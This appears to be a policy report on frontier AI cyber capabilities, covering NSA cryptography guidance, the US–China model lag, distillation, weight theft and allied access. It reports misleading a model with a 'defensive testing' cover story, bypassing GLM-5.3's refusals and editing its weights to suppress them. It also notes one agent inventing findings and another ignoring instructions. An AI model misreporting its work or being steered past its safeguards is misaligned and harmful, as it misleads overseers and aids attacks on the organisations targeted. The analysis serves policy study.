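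It makes sense to hurry even if nobody can carry out an attack yet, because spies collect encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains this practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If a hospital sends a patient's records today and upgrades next year, the upgrade won't protect a copy a spy has already made.

Some equipment is also hard to upgrade. A bedside monitor may accept new software only if it carries the maker's digital signature, and the part that checks signatures may be fixed in a chip. Anyone who could forge that signature could install their own software. The NSA therefore wants buyers to require post-quantum signatures in new equipment, and to isolate and monitor older systems they can't fix at once.

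The two companies seem to take their own findings seriously. They had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now, but have brought the target forward to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Because this is expensive, it is better evidence of concern than a public warning.

### Anthropic's separate papers on lattices

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. OpenAI and Anthropic say the papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. The timing was still awkward, because one of the papers had slightly lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in standards that the NSA was about to urge everyone to adopt.

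The main result is a method for quantum computers that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. In a hypothetical example, an old method needs 2^(n/10) steps for a problem of size n, and a new one needs 2^((log₂ n)²). The new method is faster at n = 2,000, where it takes about 2^120 steps instead of 2^200, but slower at n = 500, where it takes about 2^80 instead of 2^50.

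More than 20 cryptographers formed a group that weekend to review the work. In advice quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, they recommended continuing the move to post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer much smaller than the new attack requires could break the existing systems. They also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that a single discovery can't break them all.

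Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the government, and the secret got out when Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a scrambled version of a paper's title. Somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning. One critic called the weeks of secrecy shameful because they had caused a panic over a result with no practical effect, though that was harder to judge before experts had checked the result.

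### The NSA's request to stop

The table separates on-the-record statements from what unnamed sources told reporters. It draws mainly on thezvi's timeline, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), and The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Developers and the government discuss unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of codebreaking | Unnamed sources |
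| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google nearly stops its cryptography research | Unnamed sources |
| November 30 | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused work on possible breakthroughs | Press report |
| December 2 | The NSA calls for an immediate speed-up of the post-quantum transition | Official |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Press report |
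| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they found weaknesses | On the record |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering lasting restrictions | Two unnamed sources |
| December 6 | OpenAI's Sam Altman says in a podcast that the government will set the rules for this work | On the record |

It is unclear how much research has stopped. The AFP report *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) said the joint statement suggested that the companies were still running tests, while Reuters' sources said they had paused. Both could be right. The NSA reportedly asked the companies to leave such research to small teams in close contact with the agency, and these teams may have continued after everyone else stopped.

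VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They might need that power to run an attack or to search for a better one. The difference matters because US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. China could use a finished method on any large enough computer, but it would still have to complete the research if it stole only a promising idea.

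The restrictions under discussion go beyond a pause. The NSA may require security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and may demand to see any significant finding first. US clearances normally require citizenship, so this would exclude many researchers. The agency is also considering limiting how well commercial models can find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already adding safeguards for that purpose. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, so the NSA's influence over unreleased models may be greater than is publicly known.

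The main argument against stopping is that others can do the same mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) for the point that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do what American ones could not. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third group with a similar model might well do the same.

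But a pause can be useful even if it only delays adversaries. Replacing the old cryptography will take years, and each month without a practical attack lets more organizations finish. A pause also leaves thieves less to steal. A pause is easiest to justify for research on the older systems, because their owners have to replace them whether an attack would take two weeks or two years.

The NSA's request would be much harder to defend if it covered research on the post-quantum methods that will replace current encryption, such as Anthropic's lattice papers. Manufacturers are about to build these methods into equipment that will last for decades, so it is far better to find any serious weakness now. Public reports do not make clear whether the request covers this research.

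The NSA also has its own reason to want a first look at new weaknesses, which would help it break foreign codes as well as protect American ones. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed it had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a government standard. Someone who can predict the "random" numbers can work out secret keys. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator in 2014.

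A year later, the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 to stop NIST from spending money on consulting the NSA or CIA to alter cryptographic standards, but the measure never became law, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026). Its sponsor, Thomas Massie, now expects AI to expose secret back doors. The December findings include no public evidence of a back door. OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, which suggests they arose naturally rather than being planted.

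In this case the NSA did warn the public, and it may lose access to its foreign targets' future messages as they upgrade their encryption. But if the old encryption breaks, the NSA will be able to read any messages it has already recorded. China's intelligence services will likewise be able to read the messages they have collected.

The companies are withholding the names of the affected systems, the size of the weaknesses, their methods, and the exact dates of their discoveries. Nobody has said publicly whether the findings went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Keeping methods secret is normal in coordinated disclosure. Withholding the names of the systems makes it harder for their owners to know what to replace first, but naming them would also show attackers where to look.

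The secrecy has caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which uses elliptic-curve cryptography, complained that he had to make decisions based on "whisper networks".

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the NSA was apparently using Mythos Preview, the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic as a supplier. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all legal purposes", The Decoder reports. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep the company's products out of military systems and contracts.

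The Pentagon's position rests on the reasonable principle that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates. A commander can't pause an operation to ask a company for approval. AI also gives a supplier unusual influence, because Anthropic decides in training what Claude will refuse and can change the model's behavior with an update.

Anthropic has argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control. It is also concerned that legal limits may no longer do much to restrict surveillance in practice, because an agency may lawfully hold far more data about Americans than its staff could read, but a model could process all of it. A private company is also usually free to choose what it sells and on what terms.

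In August, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The rulings concern separate designations, so both can stand. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

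The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI supplier, since OpenAI and Google can also change their models, add filters or cut off a customer. Anthropic differs mainly in having told the Pentagon in advance what it would refuse. The designation may therefore lead other developers to state fewer limits, even though they would keep the same control over their models.

The NSA's reported use of Mythos weakens the Pentagon's case but does not make it absurd. An analyst loses some time if a model refuses to search a program for flaws, but people could die if it refuses during a military operation. The Pentagon could reasonably accept the first risk and not the second. That argument supports banning particular uses, but designating the company as a whole goes much further.

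The government could reduce its dependence by keeping a copy of a model on its own computers, where the developer could not change it or switch it off. The copy would still refuse whatever Anthropic had trained it to refuse, unless the government retrained it. It would also fall behind newer models within months. A second supplier would help more, if its model was good enough and it accepted the Pentagon's terms.

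## How can a lead be lost, and how close is China?

The release reviews and the NSA's request to pause cryptography research are most useful while American developers can do things that others can't. The best Chinese models are roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones in hacking ability. Chinese developers can catch up by improving their own models, and perhaps sooner by training on an American model's answers or stealing its weights. Foreign hackers don't need to catch up if they can trick an American model into helping them. Any developer that publishes a strong model's weights makes that model's abilities available to everyone.

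### How far behind are Chinese models?

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. British and American government testers examined it together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Before Kimi K3, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), another Beijing company. The table adds the American ExploitBench average from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

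| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed runs of "The Last Ones", out of 10 | Not stated | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly worse at building exploits. Its single completed run is still worrying, because an attacker can try many targets. At a success rate of one in ten, attacking ten small, undefended networks of this kind would give about a 65% chance of taking over at least one. As in most such tests, the American models ran without their safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

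Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi K3 was much better than GLM-5.2, mainly at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from failed approaches. But Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware targets. GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 of those challenges.

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. The company reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. In the extra four hours, Mythos 5 completed 66 more tasks and GLM-5.3 only 25, so the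 Chinese model was running out of tasks it could do.

Chinese models seem closer to the best American ones at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that researchers had already used extra prompting to get GLM-5.2 to match Mythos at finding bugs. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. As with Glasswing's totals, outsiders can't check how many of these findings were real.

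Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could easily be due to chance. In a session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page.

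Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers think a free rival is dangerous. But Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 supports Anthropic's result, because it is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

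GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, so its scores on tests built from published flaws may overstate its ability.

### Estimating the lag in months

The usual way to measure the lag is to match a Chinese model with an older American model that performs equally well and count the months between their releases. The first three rows below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6. The last row uses the ExploitBench results above.

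| Chinese model | American model it roughly equaled | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Exploit building | 4 to 5 months |

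Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so Chinese developers have since narrowed the gap. AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open models would reproduce Mythos Preview's jump in capability. In August, GLM-5.3 reproduced most of that jump, at least in exploit building.

The lag may since have grown. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The US had tightened its rules on renting out computing power in Asian data centers, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of advanced chips. But the nine-month figure is a projection of general ability and doesn't measure hacking skill. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot released a model the same month that came within a few points of Mythos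 5 on a key benchmark. Mythos 5 came out in June, so that would again be a lag of about five months. A reasonable estimate for early December is therefore four to seven months, with the longer figure more likely for attacks on whole networks.

A lag measured in months can mean a large difference in ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, within weeks of GLM-5.3 roughly equaling Mythos Preview.

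Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's NCSC, used AISI's findings to forecast that open models comparable to Astra will probably appear during 2027. A lag of four to seven months after Astra's release in early September would put them between January and April, and a nine-month lag would put them in June. The forecast assumes that Astra's abilities are no harder to reproduce than those of earlier models. It also assumes that whoever reproduces them will publish the weights, which has become less certain.

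### Training on the leader's answers

In distillation, a rival opens accounts with the leading developer, sends the developer's model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't have to break into the developer's systems. To copy the skill in the hospital example, the rival would include thousands of programs with missing checks in its questions. The answers would show how the stronger model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw and tests for it. The rival's model learns from these worked examples, so the rival doesn't have to find out by trial and error what works.

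Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. The Next Web breaks this down as more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Moonshot's questions covered coding and working as an agent, the skills that hacking ability grew out of. In April, a White House memorandum accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about suspected distillation through an industry body, although they compete on almost everything else.

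These figures are evidence of copying, but they don't measure how much the copying helped. MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, yet the strongest Chinese model for hacking comes from Z.ai, which is not among the three companies Anthropic named. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 gained its security skills through longer and more varied training of the base model it also used for GLM-5.2. Z.ai may also have used American models' answers, but the public evidence does not show this. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

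A model trained by distillation can also learn only from the answers its developer can get. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, and public models refuse most requests to build exploits, so a company copying public models would have few finished exploits to train on. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor exploit scores, which is plausible. If so, restricting access to the most dangerous skills makes them harder to copy.

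Developers have also started to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, the most useful part of the output for training a student model. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation in October and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. These defenses may slow a rival, but GLM-5.3 suggests that a capable developer can acquire much of the same skill anyway.

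### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights would be faster than distillation and would give the thief the exact model. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 2.8 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive or takes about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, provides a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop.

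| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organized cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The claim came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that neither was fully at level 3, The Free Press Journal (2026) reports. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders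 or the most advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required.

Anthropic replied in December that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, that countering advanced state hackers needed more investment, and that government and industry had to work on this together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Neither reply contradicts the rating. The reports describe a weakness rather than a theft, but a competent spy agency would try to hide that it had copied the weights.

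RAND defined its levels partly by the people and money behind an attack. Level 3 meant roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. RAND set these levels before a model could take over AISI's hardened test network for $168. If AI does more of the attackers' work, a criminal group may soon be able to mount attacks that used to need a state agency, and a developer that keeps the same defenses will become easier to steal from. Developers can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, but this doesn't remove the risk from untrustworthy employees.

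Better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to the weights. Rosen and others warn that this would slow development. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to underinvest in security, because each one bears the full loss from slowing down, while a theft harms the whole country. This supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who told the Financial Times that the companies should be required to do more.

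A Chinese agency that copied an unreleased model could begin searching for security flaws before most American defenders had the model. The theft would not give it a permanent lead, because the stolen model would not improve by itself and running it for many users takes a lot of computing power.

### Using the leader's own model

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The company had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. People made decisions at a few important points, while the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data.

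Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the hackers relied on simple, mostly open-source tools and familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its work. The campaign was new mainly because so few people could attack so many targets at once. Later models are much better at hacking and perhaps also more reliable, so a similar campaign in 2026 could do more damage.

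A spy agency that misuses an American model can use the best one on the day of release, which is one advantage over having a domestic model. But this misuse is also much easier to stop. The model ran on Anthropic's computers, so the company could see what the hackers asked and how the model responded. Vetting and monitoring work well against this kind of misuse, though the hackers' cover story worked because real security testers ask for the same things.

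Criminals use strong models too. In May 2026, Google confirmed the first known case of an AI model finding a zero-day and building an exploit that someone then used in a real attack. A criminal had used the model to get around a two-step login, according to The Next Web.

### Publishing the weights

Nobody can watch an attacker who uses an open-weight model. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

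Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing, trained it to refuse malicious requests and offered its most sensitive functions only to verified users. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models. The researchers could also edit the weights to suppress refusals. The edited GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

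The article objects that such edits are common and that running the edited model takes enormous computing power. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights. If GLM-5.3, which shares its base, is the same size, it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, or roughly ten data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each. That is far more than a laptop has, but a criminal group can rent the chips. Attackers may not have to run the model themselves. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a black market to sell access to unrestricted open models, as criminals already do with stolen passwords and malicious software.

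Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one run of its 32-step network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about seventy with the weaker DeepSeek model, which may be worth more to attackers who only want the easiest victims.

Chinese developers have recently become more careful. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their new models. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had reported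 that policy analysts thought such a change might be close.

Removing material about hacking from a model's training has a limited effect on its hacking ability. Moonshot did this, according to Colville, and its model still came close to Mythos 5 on one benchmark. Hacking skill comes largely from programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Withholding the weights would do more, but it would also make China's progress harder to track. All estimates of China's lag so far rely on models that anyone can download or use. If Chinese companies keep their best models for themselves and their government, outside tests will overstate the lag.

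### How the Chinese state learns of flaws

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The same regulations encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry and generally forbid them to publish details before a fix is available. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used program, to its foreign maintainers and the company did not promptly tell the ministry.

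Spies may get the reports quickly. A 2023 study by the Atlantic Council found that the ministry shares them with a national response center, whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft said the rules had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by hackers based in China. This evidence is circumstantial, because neither source traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. But most of the flaws are still unpatched when the reports arrive, so the reports would be useful to an attacker.

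AI could greatly increase the number of flaws reported through this system. The Chinese security company 360 says that its tool Tulongfeng has found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities have confirmed 105 of them. American companies have no similar duty to report, so China's government could learn of more usable flaws than the US government even if Chinese models find fewer than American ones.

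### How China describes the American models

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, presented Tulongfeng in June as "China's version of Mythos". He warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans can scan Chinese systems for flaws while Chinese companies have nothing comparable. Chinese state media had also written of Mythos's "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities", according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*.

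Zhou sells security software, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. He is also a member of China's top political advisory body, and his argument mirrors Anthropic's claim that the US and its allies need a decisive lead. He admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic ability, but said that 360 made up for this by combining them with security experts, databases of flaws and automated tools. The Arizona State team's success with older models on Linux suggests that this approach can work, but nobody outside China has tested Tulongfeng.

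The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes Zhou comparing Mythos to nuclear weapons and calling for an "equivalent strategic deterrent". He took the June export order against Fable 5 as proof that Washington wants a monopoly. The nuclear comparison is weak because a country can't reveal which security flaws it can exploit without its rival fixing them, and states already hack each other constantly without being deterred. But if officials in Beijing share his view, each new American restriction will strengthen the case for spending more on a Chinese equivalent.

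Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, estimated in June that China would have a Mythos-class model before the first quarter of 2027. His company came close to that level in exploit building in August, according to measurements by CAISI and Anthropic.

### Does restricting access protect the lead?

Restrictions on who may use a model work against distillation and deceptive use, because both depend on getting an account. They do not affect a rival's own research, and a thief who has the weights can ignore them. Chinese companies could not legally use Mythos Preview, yet within five months Z.ai came close to matching its exploit-building ability. Anthropic's decision not to sell the model to everyone may have delayed Z.ai, but nobody knows by how much.

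Restricting access to models hurts defenders, including those in allied countries. Saxe complains that the US denied its own defenders access to Mythos just as attackers got a nearly comparable open model. The Next Web describes a choice between slowing the spread of defensive tools to allies and speeding up the transfer of offensive ones to adversaries.

At the illustrative rates in the earlier model of the race, a four-month lead lets software makers with strong AI find 28% of existing flaws before attackers catch up. Strict limits might stretch the lead to nine months but deny strong AI to half of the makers, who would keep searching at the old rate of 0.1 a year. Makers with access would then find 53% of the flaws and the rest would find 7%, for an average of 30%. The average would rise by only two percentage points even though the lead had more than doubled, and the makers without access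 would find 7% instead of 28%.

A longer lead seems a poor goal if it requires excluding many allied defenders. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China could not say how big would be enough. Without a target, any restriction that adds a month to the lead looks worthwhile, however much it harms defenders.

Some measures avoid this trade-off. Allies lose nothing when a developer protects its weights better, catches fraudulent accounts or hides its model's reasoning from people who want to copy it. Limits on advanced chips for China don't take a model away from a German software maker either, and the reported delays at Z.ai suggest that the limits slow Chinese developers. Anthropic's practice of giving customers a model's findings without direct access to the model may also help, because a rival learns much less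 from a finished patch than from thousands of answers to questions it chose.

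## What can countries without a leading developer do?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost both models within hours, even if they used them through the big cloud services. Some companies' automated work stopped mid-task. Customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, because the US government had forbidden Anthropic to supply them. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

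Woodward and Rogoyski treat this dependence as a threat to national security. They argue that strong models are becoming part of a country's cyber defense, and that the United States or China can withdraw them in days. Meanwhile, attackers can get similar abilities from open-weight models or through ordinary accounts. A country could therefore lose access to the best models for defense while attackers still use those models, or nearly equivalent ones, against it.

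The argument relies heavily on a single episode, as Woodward and Rogoyski admit. Fable 5 was back after 19 days, and the order covered only one company, so a customer with an OpenAI account could have switched to GPT-5.5. It is also unclear how much harm a longer exclusion would do. Chinese firms without Mythos Preview disclosed far fewer additional flaws than the Glasswing firms, but Mosk found no clear difference in attacks. The danger is plausible, but so far nobody has shown that a country suffered a serious break-in because it lost access to a model.

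### Why not train a competing model?

The cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to estimates by Epoch AI that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If a country matched the leaders' spending this year and kept its budget the same, it could pay for 42% of a leading run next year and 17% the year after. It would also need the computers. A cluster of 100,000 specialized chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the center of Britain's public AI program, draws about 5 megawatts.

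Even very rich countries still depend on others for AI despite heavy spending. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It still uses American chips, and to get them it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Experienced researchers are also scarce, and the leading companies pay them very well.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, according to a 2024 estimate, so after two years it takes about an eighth as much. A determined country can therefore build a model as capable as last year's best. But that model may be far behind in hacking, where ability can jump within a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy test on every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra, a few months newer, passed it every time.

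Japan and India have smaller goals. Japan pays for some domestic models and computers to fall back on, but still buys from foreign suppliers. India supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for uses such as health and education. Such a model could help a hospital talk to its patients, but it probably wouldn't find a missing security check in the hospital's server software.

### Negotiating for access

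Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments seek standing guarantees of access to AI models, like those for energy or weapons supplies. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it cut them off. Seeking these guarantees costs little money, though the United States may ask for concessions in return, as it did with the Emirates.

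A guarantee is only useful if the country that gave it honors it in an emergency. Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The US deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US.

The EU took months to get access to Mythos. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed approval from the US as well as Anthropic, and American officials at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. Anthropic made an offer in late May. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the two sides still had to settle what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. The June export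 order then complicated the talks. On September 10 the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency could not use Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

The delay in getting Mythos 5 mattered less because the EU could also turn to OpenAI. The EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and by September 11 ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra too, as BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Astra had come out eight days earlier and was better than Mythos 5 at multi-stage attacks. Competition between the American companies gave the EU an alternative when one company delayed access, but it would not help against an order that covered both. ENISA can use its access to learn what the models do and warn others,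 but a German software maker can't use ENISA's account to scan its own code.

Britain started from a stronger position because developers value AISI's tests. Info.sk reports that AISI was the only organization outside the United States among the roughly 40 that first received Mythos Preview. Most other governments had to rely on what Anthropic said about its own product. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that on April 15, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, technology secretary Liz Kendall cited AISI's findings in an open letter telling company boards to prepare.

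But Britain could not count on keeping this access. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organizations, the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Yet AISI had tested Astra before its release that month, so either the policy was new or officials applied it unevenly.

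The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI's expertise gave him something to bargain with, and Britain regained access within weeks, but it still has no public guarantee that this access will last.

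### Running models on national computers

A country can reduce its need for such guarantees by running models on computers it controls. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a country without a leading developer could buy.

| What the country buys | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign model |
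| Legal control over data, and the power to inspect systems in use | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| An open-weight model adapted to national needs | Less than $10 million per model | Needs that foreign suppliers neglect |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use the models |

Domestic computing capacity does not help a country if the only good models run on a foreign company's servers. A developer might license a government to run its own copy, but few would readily hand over the weights of their strongest model. The realistic fallback is an open-weight model, which Hugging Face used after the July break-in.

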